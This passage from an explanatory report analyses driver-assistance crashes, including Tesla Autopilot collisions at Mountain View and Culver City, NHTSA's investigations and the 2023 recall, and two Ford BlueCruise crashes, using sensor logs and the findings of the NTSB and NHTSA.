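| 5.9 s | 64.1 mph | 560 ft (171 m) | Autosteer steers left, towards the gore |
| About 5 s | Not given | Not given | Autosteer loses the lane lines and begins following lines to the left |
| 3.9 s | 61.9 mph | 375 ft (114 m) | The cruise control no longer detects a vehicle ahead, and the car begins to accelerate |
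| About 3.5 s | Not given | Not given | Near the centre of the gore, Autosteer tracks the lines on both sides of it |
| 0 s | 70.8 mph | 0 | The car hits the attenuator |

The Tesla turned away from the vehicle ahead, which probably stayed in its lane. With no vehicle left to follow, the cruise control sped the car up towards 75 mph.

The car still had room to stop when it began to accelerate, 114 metres from the attenuator. Stopping from 62 mph takes about 48 metres with hard braking and about 78 metres with the cruise control's gentler braking. The collision warning gave no alert and automatic emergency braking did not activate, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020). Huang did not brake or steer away.

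### Following the wrong lines

Poland reports that the car's sensors recognised neither the poor lane markings on the right side of the gore nor the damaged attenuator.

The line on the right side of the gore, which also marked the left edge of Huang's lane, had faded. *NTSB report on Tesla Autopilot Silicon Valley Fatality is out*, a 2020 post on 4brad by Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars and often drives this stretch in his own Tesla, gives a likely sequence. Autopilot failed to detect the faded line and treated the line on the far side of the gore as the left edge of its lane. When the near line became clearer, Autopilot treated it as the right edge. It then treated the gore as a lane, although the two sides were spreading apart.

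NTSB investigators were less definite. *Model X Crash on US-101 (Mountain View, CA)*, a forum thread, includes a partial transcript of the board's February 2020 meeting, at which an investigator named three possible factors: the faded line, bright light, and the vehicle 80 feet ahead, which may have hidden the markings. Investigators had taken the Autopilot computer to Tesla to look for video, but the crash had damaged it too badly.

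Bright light is a plausible factor. At 9:27 a.m. the sun was about 26 degrees above the horizon in the east-southeast. US-101 is signed as southbound but runs roughly southeast there, so the sun was more or less ahead of the car, though well above the road.

According to the transcript, Huang's family and friends told investigators that the car had headed for the barrier about seven of every ten times he passed the gore. Huang texted a friend on March 19 that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the median that morning. The Nation's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that the NTSB also found an earlier leftward steering movement at the same place, which Huang corrected.

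An error that happens this often probably has a lasting cause, and the worn paint is the best candidate because it was there every day. The repetition doesn't rule out the sun, though, because a commuter who passes at about the same time each morning sees the sun in about the same place.

### The obstacle at the end of the "lane"

The failure to detect the attenuator needs a separate explanation from the steering error. Once Autopilot was following the two sides of the gore, its mistaken path led straight to the attenuator, so software checking that path for obstacles would have been checking the right place.

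Part of the explanation may be that the system was not designed to detect an object like a crash attenuator. Tesla told NHTSA that emergency braking on first-generation cars was meant for vehicles traveling in the same general direction. Huang's car had the next generation of hardware, however, so that description may not apply to it.

The NTSB named the limitations of collision avoidance systems as one of seven safety issues in the crash. It found, in a passage quoted by The Truth About Cars, that for partial automation to be safe at high speed, these systems "must be able to effectively detect potential hazards" and warn drivers of them.

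The damage may also have made the attenuator harder to recognise. The crushed attenuator had lost the yellow and black plate that an intact one has on its front. EEJournal compared photographs of the two and described the damaged one as a low-contrast obstacle that a person would still recognise as a hazard but a neural network might not. Templeton presumed that Tesla had not trained its networks on crumpled attenuators. Neither had access to the software's output, and nobody has shown that the car would have braked for an intact attenuator.

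### One set of cameras, two tasks

An investigator told the board that Autopilot relied mainly on its vision system to predict the car's path. Radar could not have helped much, because flat lane markings return no useful echo. The car also used its cameras to look for obstacles, so the obstacle detection that should have caught the steering error depended at least partly on the same cameras that had led to it.

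Emergency braking on first-generation Teslas required the camera and radar to agree. No public document establishes whether the 2017 Model X had the same rule. If it did, the cameras alone could have caused the car to steer toward the barrier and prevented emergency braking, whatever the radar detected.

But the two failures didn't necessarily have the same cause just because both tasks used the same cameras. Of the three factors the investigators named, only bright light could plausibly have caused both, since faded paint affects only lane detection and a crushed attenuator affects only obstacle detection. The investigators raised bright light only to explain the steering. Two separate weaknesses in the camera software fit the evidence at least as well as a single cause.

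The road layout links the two failures even if they are independent in the software. A gore often ends in a barrier or an attenuator, so a car that mistakes a gore for a lane is likely to need its obstacle detection a few seconds later. It is much more likely to meet a fixed obstacle than a car on an ordinary stretch of road.

A detailed map could have provided a check with different weaknesses. The investigator told the board that some other manufacturers used road maps for redundancy. Templeton argued that a map showing the gore and the barrier could have prevented the steering error, and that a car should not drive into a place where its map shows concrete. Maps go out of date when road crews repaint the lines, but they do not depend on the paint being visible at the time.

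### What the radar may have received

The barrier and the attenuator should have returned strong radar echoes, but according to Templeton, a car in the correct lane would have received nearly the same echoes. Drivers pass this barrier safely all day, so a car can't brake merely because its radar detects a fixed object ahead and slightly to the left.

The radar would have needed to measure direction precisely to tell a barrier in the car's path from one beside it. If the barrier stands 4 metres to the left of a car in the correct lane, it is only 2 degrees off the car's path at 114 metres. Templeton put the horizontal resolution of such radars at about 5 degrees at best. At 50 metres the angle grows to 4.6 degrees, but by then Huang's car was travelling at about 67 mph and needed 56 metres to stop. A radar can locate an isolated object more precisely than this, but the gore was next to a rising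 exit ramp and other fixed structures.

This is an engineer's reconstruction, and no published radar data from the crash can test it. The radar software may have discarded the echo along with other stationary returns, accepted the echo but placed the object beside the car's path, or reported an obstacle ahead that the cameras did not confirm. The car would have behaved as it did in any of these cases.

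### What Huang was doing

The NTSB thought Huang had probably been distracted by *Three Kingdoms*, a strategy game that was the frontmost open app on his phone during the drive. According to the NTSB's preliminary report in the AI Incident Database, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 34 seconds in the last minute before the crash, and not at all in the last six seconds.

Neither fact proves that Huang was distracted. Templeton pointed out that the car measures turning force on the wheel, so hands resting lightly on it can go undetected. Phones exchange data even when nobody is touching them. The strongest evidence of distraction is that Huang did nothing as his car left its lane at a place where he had corrected it before.

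Tesla emphasised that the driver had about five seconds and 150 metres of unobstructed view of the barrier. He could have steered back into his lane in that time. The clear view also makes it unlikely that anything was blocking the forward cameras, which look through the same windshield.

### Tesla's software changes

Wagman reports that, according to the NTSB, Tesla's changes after the crash included update 2018.10.4, which was meant to improve how the software recognized faded lane markings and predicted the car's path. The update also changed how the software estimated depth, detected vehicles and matched camera detections with radar detections ("vision-radar association" in the NTSB's words).

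Poor matching could have kept Huang's car from braking, but the update doesn't show that it did, because Tesla was revising much of the vision system at the same time. The update may not have been a response to the crash, because Tesla's version numbers begin with the year and week, and week 10 of 2018 was in early March, before the crash.

Update 2018.23 made the car warn sooner when it detected no hands on the wheel and had neither a valid lane line nor a vehicle to follow. In Huang's crash, the car lacked both for only about 0.4 seconds, after it lost the vehicle ahead and before it recovered a lane line. The new warning could also respond to an unusual lane line, which might have given him more time.

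The same update added a form of braking that did not use the radar. The software estimated from camera images alone where the driveable space ahead ended. If the car approached that boundary, it would sound a chime and brake as hard as it could, even for an object it could not identify. The system no longer needed the cameras to recognise a crushed attenuator, or the radar to confirm it, before braking.

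The warning could come up to 2.5 seconds before a collision. At the speeds recorded at Mountain View, hard braking at that point would have stopped the car about 20 metres before the barrier. If the software had detected the boundary only 1.5 seconds before the collision, the car would still have hit the barrier at about 30 mph. Tesla intended the function mainly to alert drivers and make crashes less severe, and did not expect it to prevent every crash at highway speed.

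Software that looks for the end of the open road could also mistake the pavement visible beneath a trailer for more road. In listing the difficulties at Delray Beach, Poland notes that there was enough "free space" under the trailer for a vehicle to pass. That crash happened about nine months after week 23 of 2018, but no public record shows whether the car had the function or what it estimated.

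### Tests for barriers

In 2020 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA test collision avoidance systems against common obstacles, including vehicles seen from the side and traffic safety hardware such as attenuators. The tests would be part of the New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for buyers. A good test would need to check that the car brakes for a barrier in its path and that it drives past the same barrier in the correct lane without braking.

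NHTSA (2020) replied that it was researching additional tests and might later add them to the programme. It gave crossing traffic, left turns, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as examples, but did not mention barriers or attenuators.

The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, and the ease of misusing it, posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA answered that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted "at this time". It later opened the investigation that preceded Tesla's recall of December 2023. The NTSB's older recommendation was to verify that Level 2 systems operate only in suitable conditions. NHTSA saw no practical way to devise one method for every system and condition. That objection is reasonable for weather and light but weaker for road type, which Tesla's cars could already identify.

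In 2023 the NTSB classified NHTSA's response on obstacle testing as acceptable but left the recommendation open. That August, NTSB (2023) commented on a proposed federal standard for automatic emergency braking. The standard's vehicle tests would run at up to 62 mph and use a target shaped like a compact car. The NTSB doubted that these tests would address a crash like the one at Mountain View, and asked NHTSA to consider at least examining manufacturers' technical documents on how their systems handle roadside hardware.

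NHTSA has since finalised the standard, which requires emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. NHTSA still lists the recommendation to test for common obstacles as open. The NTSB's comments on the proposal raised a similar doubt about stopped vehicles that don't resemble the test target, such as the fire truck parked at an angle in Culver City.

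## Fire trucks and police cars parked in the lane

The fire crew in Culver City had parked its truck across a lane of Interstate 405 to deal with a collision on the other side of the freeway. The crash into the truck was the slowest of the four that the NTSB examined closely, and the only one in which the driver received a warning.

### The last 15 seconds at Culver City

At 8:40 a.m. on January 22, 2018, a 2014 Model S on Autopilot was heading south in heavy traffic. The driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph, although he remembered setting it to 65, the speed limit. The table shows the data that Tesla downloaded from the car and gave to the NTSB.

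| Time before impact | Speed | Vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | Rises from 9 to 18 mph | 30 to 46 ft (9 to 14 m) away |
| 7 to 4 s | 21 mph | A different vehicle; the gap shrinks from 148 to 108 ft (45 to 33 m) |
| 4 to 3 s | About 21 mph | Changes lanes to the right |
| 3 to 0 s | Rises from 21 to 31 mph | None |
| 0.49 s | Not given | None; the car detects a stationary object and warns the driver |

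The second vehicle, a large SUV or pickup, slowed and then steered around the fire truck. With no vehicle left to follow, the cruise control accelerated the Tesla towards 80 mph. The Tesla hit the fire truck at 30.9 mph, and neither the driver nor the car had braked.

If the car accelerated steadily, it covered about 35 metres in the last three seconds. Braking from 21 mph at 6 metres per second squared, which is gentler than an emergency stop, would have stopped it in about 7 metres. Mild braking at 1.3 metres per second squared would have stopped it within the 35 metres.

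The car lost only part of this margin by accelerating. Even with its braking limited to 4.9 metres per second squared, the cruise control could still have stopped the car if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared could have started as late as 0.8 seconds before. The car hit the truck because the software detected it only 0.49 seconds before the impact, too late to stop at either rate.

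By then the car was about 7 metres from the truck and probably travelling at 29 mph. Allowing a moment for the brakes to take effect, hard braking from that point would still have left the car hitting the truck at about 20 mph. The lower speed would have helped, because a car at 20 mph has less than half the kinetic energy of one at 31 mph.

### Which sensor was late?

Investigators had no camera data from the car, and the recorded detection of "a stationary object" isn't attributed to either sensor.

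The camera may have detected the fire truck late because it saw the truck at an angle, an unusual shape that the software might have been slow to classify. The radar may have been late because it had never tracked the truck in motion. The vehicle ahead also hid at least part of the truck from both sensors. Four seconds before the impact, that vehicle was 33 metres ahead of the Tesla and the truck was about 44 metres ahead, so the other driver changed lanes only about 11 metres from the truck.

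Some common explanations don't fit this crash well. The warning in Tesla's manual and the filtering of stationary radar returns apply mainly at high speed, but this car was traveling at 21 mph. The crash also happened in daylight, when flashing lights disturb camera software much less than at night.

The car gave a warning but did not brake. Emergency braking on this car needed confirmation from both sensors, and perhaps only one had confirmed the truck. The system may also have run out of time.

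### A driver who saw the other car move

The driver told the NTSB that he noticed the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or something similar in his left hand. His phone records show no calls or texts in those minutes, but he could still have been using an app.

A driver watching the road could have avoided the crash. Someone who took 1.5 seconds to react to the truck would have had at least another 1.5 seconds to brake, and could have stopped several metres short of it.

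The car had done little to keep him watching the road. He used Autopilot for 29 minutes on this trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. On a divided highway at 8 to 25 mph, the software waited ten minutes before telling a driver to hold the wheel, compared with two or three minutes above 45 mph. The ten-minute wait suited slow traffic in that rear-end collisions there are usually mild, but it left drivers unprompted where the car in front is likely to swerve around something. Tesla later reduced the wait at low speeds to two minutes.

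### Cut-outs on a test track

The NTSB calls the lane change at Culver City a cut-out, in which the lead vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a stopped one. Later in 2018, Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, included this manoeuvre in tests of ten cars with cruise control and lane centring. *2018 Automated Driving Tests* (2018) explains that when the car ahead abruptly leaves the lane to avoid a stationary vehicle, the system has only a short time to identify what is ahead. A robot-controlled dummy vehicle made the manoeuvre repeatable.

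Testers also drove each of the ten cars towards a stationary car with nothing in between. The Tesla Model S did best, with its cruise control stopping it at every speed tested, up to 130 km/h (81 mph), according to Euro NCAP's *Automated Driving 2018* (2018). Most of the others could stop this way only at speeds up to about 60 km/h, according to Schram's *Euro NCAP's First Step to Assess Automated Driving Systems*. Above that speed they depended on collision warnings or emergency braking, and the Audi, BMW, DS and Nissan had neither beyond 80 to 90 km/h.

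In the cut-out test, the same Model S responded and issued warnings very late or not at all. All ten cars showed limitations in this test, and Schram concluded that a driver always has to respond before the car does.

The contrast is useful because both tests used the same sensors and type of obstacle. The Tesla's software could accept a stationary car as a target at motorway speed, which is further evidence that it did not discard every stationary return. In the cut-out, it lacked time to build up enough evidence. But the result doesn't transfer directly to Culver City, because the tested car was newer, its target was an ordinary car on a clear track, and the Culver City car had three to four seconds, which may be more than the test allowed.

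Euro NCAP had reservations about the Tesla's success with the plainly visible car. Drivers learn to expect a system to stop by itself when it does so almost every time, but they have to brake themselves in a cut-out. Schram argued that a car offering so much help should monitor the driver directly, which the Model S did not. The driver at Culver City, who had owned his car for about six months, described Autopilot as reliable.

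### Sixteen crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes

NHTSA opened an investigation on August 13, 2021, after counting eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The earliest was in Culver City. The crashes killed one person and injured 17, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. Every Tesla was using Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control as it approached.

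In June 2022 the agency moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage. It had added six crashes and dropped one, in Laguna Beach, because the vehicle the Tesla hit was parked out of traffic with its lights off. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives the results for the remaining sixteen. Some of these involved road-maintenance trucks carrying crash attenuators, not emergency vehicles. All sixteen happened on limited-access highways, where Tesla intended drivers to use Autopilot.

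In most of the sixteen crashes, a forward collision warning sounded immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

Available video showed that a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before the crash. At 65 mph, a car covers 232 metres in that time. It needs about 53 metres to stop with hard braking, or 86 metres with the cruise control's gentler braking. As at Culver City, the cars had plenty of room to stop but used very little of it.

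### Late detection in most cases

These results differ from those at Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach, where the cars gave no warning. Since a car that warns or brakes has detected something, the system did register an obstacle in most of the sixteen crashes, but too late. If any of the first-generation cars braked, both sensors must have detected the obstacle before the impact, because of the agreement rule.

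This series of crashes can't show which sensor was slower, because NHTSA published no detection times for either sensor. It also published no figures for how much emergency braking slowed the cars. Some of the cars may not have had radar, since the investigation covered model years up to 2022 and Tesla began leaving radar out of some cars in May 2021. A missing warning is also hard to interpret, because the software could have discarded a detection at any stage.

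Darkness may have raised the risk of these crashes, but confirming that would require knowing how many emergency scenes Teslas passed safely by day and by night. Even then, the cause would be unclear. Feldman and colleagues found that flashing lights disturb object detectors, especially at night, but unlit parts of a truck are also harder to see at night, and drivers are more often tired.

Eight seconds away, a person can recognise flares and flashing lights as a sign of trouble before knowing which lane is blocked, but software that looks only for a vehicle in its own lane can't use that clue. At that distance, 232 metres, the back of a truck 2.5 metres wide is about 11 pixels wide in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which is too small to reasonably expect a confident detection. At 86 metres, the truck is 29 pixels wide, and the cruise control could still have stopped a car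 travelling at 65 mph.

### Teaching the car to recognise the lights

In late September 2021, six weeks after the investigation opened, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update to detect flashing emergency lights in low light. A car that detected such lights with Autopilot engaged would alert the driver and change its speed, according to a description quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices for its Autopilot system* (2021).

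This approach is sensible because the car can slow down in response to the lights without having to recognise the stopped vehicle behind them, which the lights make harder. But it would not have been designed for a morning crash like the one in Culver City, and it doesn't help when a broken-down truck has no emergency lights. It also relies on the camera and adds no new sensor.

The update also raised a legal problem. US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to notify the regulator and start a recall. In a letter of October 12, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla which events had prompted the update, which cars had received it, and whether Tesla would file a recall or could justify not doing so. Even when the fix is a software download, a recall puts the defect on record and lets the regulator check whether the fix works.

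The agency did not evaluate the update in its published summaries from 2024. At least one of the sixteen crashes, in Desert Center, California, in January 2022, happened after the update was released. That crash alone doesn't show that the update failed, because it is unclear whether the car had it.

### How long the hazards were visible

NHTSA went on to review 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out not to be involved. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

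- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver appears to have switched off Autosteer by accident, by turning the wheel, and the car left the road while the cruise control was still on.

Other types of Autopilot crash were also common, but all 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were in the frontal group, in which the car failed to stop for something in its way. Those crashes killed 14 people.

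For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The table gives NHTSA's results, with a last column added to show how far a car travels in that time at 65 mph.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 291 m or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 145 to 291 m |
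| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 58 to 145 m |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Less than 58 m |

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 97 metres, or 3.3 seconds of warning, to stop from 65 mph. At that speed, an attentive driver could have avoided all 59 crashes in the top two rows and some of those in the third. A car that braked without delay would need 53 metres, so in principle it could have stopped in time in almost all of the crashes.

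That comparison slightly favors a perfect automatic brake, because the frontal group includes crossing traffic, such as the trailer near Warrenton, Virginia, and a minor in North Carolina who had just got off a school bus. A person can see these hazards and predict trouble before anything is in the car's lane. This objection is weaker for a fire truck already parked across the lane.

### Hands on the wheel, no response

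Few of the drivers used the time they had to brake or steer. In 135 incidents with suitable data, NHTSA found that 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or did so less than a second before the crash, and 78 per cent did not steer or did so less than a second before.

These percentages describe only crashes. They leave out drivers who noticed a parked fire truck and braked in time, so a sample of crashes will always contain many drivers who did not respond, even if almost everyone using Autopilot usually does.

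Eleven of the sixteen crashes with emergency and maintenance vehicles had detailed data. According to NHTSA, none of these drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although the car had detected hands on the wheel in every case. (Culver City was presumably not one of the eleven.) Only two of the drivers had received an attention alert in the five minutes before the crash. In a broader set of 43 Autopilot crashes with good data, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second before impact.

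Most of these drivers had a hand on the wheel, which was what the car checked for. They could pass that check while looking elsewhere, so more frequent reminders to hold the wheel would probably not have helped them. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had already criticized steering-wheel force as a poor substitute for measuring attention.

NHTSA compared Tesla with other makers of Level 2 systems and called it an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on drivers with a system that would operate almost anywhere. Autopilot also resisted a driver's attempts to steer and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Having to overcome that resistance and switch Autosteer back on after every small correction gives drivers a reason not to steer.

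After the Culver City findings, Tesla told reporters that its data showed drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance (Fortune, 2019). But the data have a large gap, because Tesla mostly learns of a crash automatically only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and according to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Highway miles are also safer than city miles, whether a person or a system is driving. These problems don't disprove Tesla's claim, but they mean the published crash rates can't establish it.

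The pattern in the 211 frontal crashes appeared in every version of Tesla's hardware, so it did not depend on the old single camera or on having a radar. But NHTSA did not publish crash rates for each version, so the crashes don't show whether the newer cars detected obstacles sooner or whether removing the radar made things worse.

### A recall about attention

Tesla's recall of December 12, 2023, covered 2,031,220 cars. The company did not accept NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings and controls, according to Electrek (2024). NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, which Tesla delivered as a software update:

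- Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, turning the wheel by accident cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.
- The car checked more strictly for attention when approaching traffic lights or similar controls away from highways.
- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
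- Drivers whom the system repeatedly had to cut off for inattention lost Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the text of the attention warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

None of these changes would make the car detect a parked fire truck sooner. NHTSA had treated the limits of detection as a given. It described the frontal crashes as cases where the car encountered something beyond Autopilot's abilities and the driver was not ready to take over. In NHTSA's view, the defect was that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention.

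There is a good case for requiring warnings and lockouts instead of better detection. They can reach two million cars within weeks and help against hazards nobody has anticipated, and more than half of the measured hazards were visible for at least five seconds. Requiring better detection would have meant specifying how early a car must recognise a fire truck, an overturned trailer or a crushed barrier, and no US test did that.

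The recall's success depends on whether the car can detect that a driver has stopped watching the road. The drivers in the eleven crashes would have passed a check for hands on the wheel. A camera inside the car can detect inattention better, but some of the recalled cars don't have one. Unless the car also gets better at detecting stationary vehicles, it will respond as late as before whenever the monitoring misses a lapse in attention.

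### Doubts about the recall

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override.

Twenty crashes show that the update did not eliminate any of the three types. Determining whether it made them rarer would also require knowing how far the updated cars had driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update.

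The agency also had doubts about the changes themselves. Its test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

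NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) states that 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, had the update installed by January 2026. That figure does not measure how well the update works. NHTSA had announced no decision in its inquiry by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

### A sleeping driver near Fairfield

Shortly before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit the back of a parked California Highway Patrol car. Officers had closed several lanes after a fatal crash. Two officers standing behind the patrol car ran out of the way. Two sitting inside were seriously injured, but both left the hospital the next day, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

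The driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, told officers he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving also requires the driver to watch the road. Investigators said he was not drunk. His statement is evidence that the system was on, but data from the car would be needed to confirm this and to establish whether the car detected the patrol car or tried to brake.

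The scene closely resembled those in NHTSA's original series, with a police car, flares and cones on a freeway at night. If the driver's account is right, a newer system failed in the kind of scene that Tesla's 2021 update was meant to handle, and the system's monitoring did not prevent him from sleeping as the car approached. One crash can't show how often this happens, or whether the newer system handles such scenes better than Autopilot did.

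The recall inquiry would not cover this crash, because NHTSA excluded Full Self-Driving from it. The agency is investigating that system separately. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* reports that in 2026 the agency upgraded the separate investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, with concerns about poor visibility and the effectiveness of the system's warnings.

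## Stopped-vehicle crashes with other sensor designs

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, and three people died. Like the Teslas, the Mach-E combines a camera with radar. The Ford crashes are some evidence that the Tesla crashes did not come from a flaw peculiar to Tesla's hardware or software.

### Two Fords in hands-free mode

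BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on highways that Ford has mapped and approved, as long as they watch the road. According to the NTSB, both cars had one forward camera behind the windscreen, a mid-range radar in the middle of the front bumper and four short-range radars at the corners.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24. A Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda would have been in clear view for about 12 seconds. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. Because of that gap, the NTSB concluded that the crash was not a cut-out, in which a vehicle ahead hides the obstacle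 until the last moment, as happened with the fire truck at Culver City.

The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, on a poorly lit stretch of Interstate 95 with roadworks and a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. A Hyundai Genesis had swerved around the stopped cars shortly before. The NTSB couldn't determine whether the Genesis had hidden them from the Mach-E until too late.

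Neither Ford braked in the seconds before impact, and neither driver did.

### What the Philadelphia car recorded

The San Antonio car should have stored data from its camera and radar, but it recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost electrical power. The Philadelphia car stored this data five times a second for the last two seconds. Its log is much more detailed than any public data from the four Tesla crashes. The table shows the log alongside the distance to the Elantra, calculated from the Ford's speed.

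| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | What the combined camera and radar system reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right | None |
| 1.8 s | 57 m | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle | None |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead | None |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead | None |
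| 0 s | 0 m | A stationary vehicle | Collision warning requested, no braking |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which by then was in the next lane. "No vehicle" means the software had not accepted anything as the vehicle ahead. The log leaves out other objects the car was tracking, so the radar may already have received an echo from the Elantra.

A separate entry shows that the camera system detected no threat at any point, so the NTSB thought the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar. If so, this is a documented case of the radar detecting a real obstacle when the camera system did not.

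The Elantra is nevertheless recognisable in a camera frame from one second before impact, about 30 metres ahead in the Ford's lane, although the stored image is only 160 pixels wide. The frame from two seconds before impact shows only lights or reflectors in the distance. In the Delray Beach video, too, people could recognise an obstacle that the car did not brake for.

An either-sensor rule would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because the radar detected the Elantra so late. If the Ford had braked at full force at that moment, it would still have hit the Elantra at more than 60 mph. Hard braking two seconds before impact could just about have stopped the Ford, which needed about 63 metres and had 64.

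### Cruise control that ignores stationary cars

Ford's cruise control would not have slowed for either obstacle even if the sensors had detected it early. According to the NTSB, Ford designed the system not to respond to stationary vehicles, defined as those the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is travelling above 65 mph. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which upgraded the agency's inquiry into these crashes, describes the same restriction but puts the threshold at 62 mph. Both cars were travelling faster than 70 mph, so the restriction applied under either figure.

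Two agencies have documented that Ford's software gave less weight to stationary objects at high speed. Ford told the NTSB that it did this because of the risk of false braking. The evidence that Tesla's software did the same is indirect.

A speed threshold makes some engineering sense because a faster car has to start braking further from an obstacle. If Ford's cruise control brakes as gently as Tesla's, it needs 78 metres to stop from 62 mph and 114 metres from 74.7 mph. A sign 5 metres above the radar is 3.7 degrees above the horizontal at 78 metres but only 2.5 degrees at 114 metres, where it is harder to distinguish from a truck on the road.

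The threshold is much harder to defend when drivers can go hands-free. Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, including at speeds where the cruise control ignored every vehicle that had been stationary from the start. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the threshold. A driver whose car had slowed for stopped traffic at 55 mph could reasonably have expected it to do the same at 75 mph.

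NHTSA reviewed 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents involving the Mach-E and other Fords and found a pattern of drivers alleging that the cruise control had not reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle. Many had not expected this, and either they or the emergency braking system had to brake hard.

Emergency braking, by contrast, could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, according to the manual. But it activated only at confidence level 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the Philadelphia car detected the Elantra at level 0. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect any current camera and radar system to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

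Ford's design uses a graded score instead of the agreement rule on first-generation Teslas, but it probably had the same effect in Philadelphia. The NTSB suggested that a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. The crash therefore doesn't separate the effect of the scene from that of the fusion rule, but it makes a fault specific to Tesla an unlikely general explanation.

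### Drivers rated as attentive

The probable cause statements begin with the drivers, as in the Tesla cases. The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's screen and looked at the road for at most about one of the last five seconds before the crash. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone.

For San Antonio, the NTSB also listed the inability of Ford's system, including its emergency braking, "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead" as a contributing factor. This finding is more direct than any it made about Tesla's sensors. For Philadelphia, it instead cited the driver's speed and a design that let her use BlueCruise at 27 mph over the limit. The NTSB concluded that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not have handled either situation. Its investigators did not test the sensors themselves, so they based this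 conclusion on existing test programmes and Ford's statements.

The cameras that tracked the drivers' gaze in both cars rated them as attentive for the last five seconds before the crash, although gaze should be a better check on attention than force on the steering wheel. The system gave a warning only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The Philadelphia driver was apparently holding her phone in line with the road, so the camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

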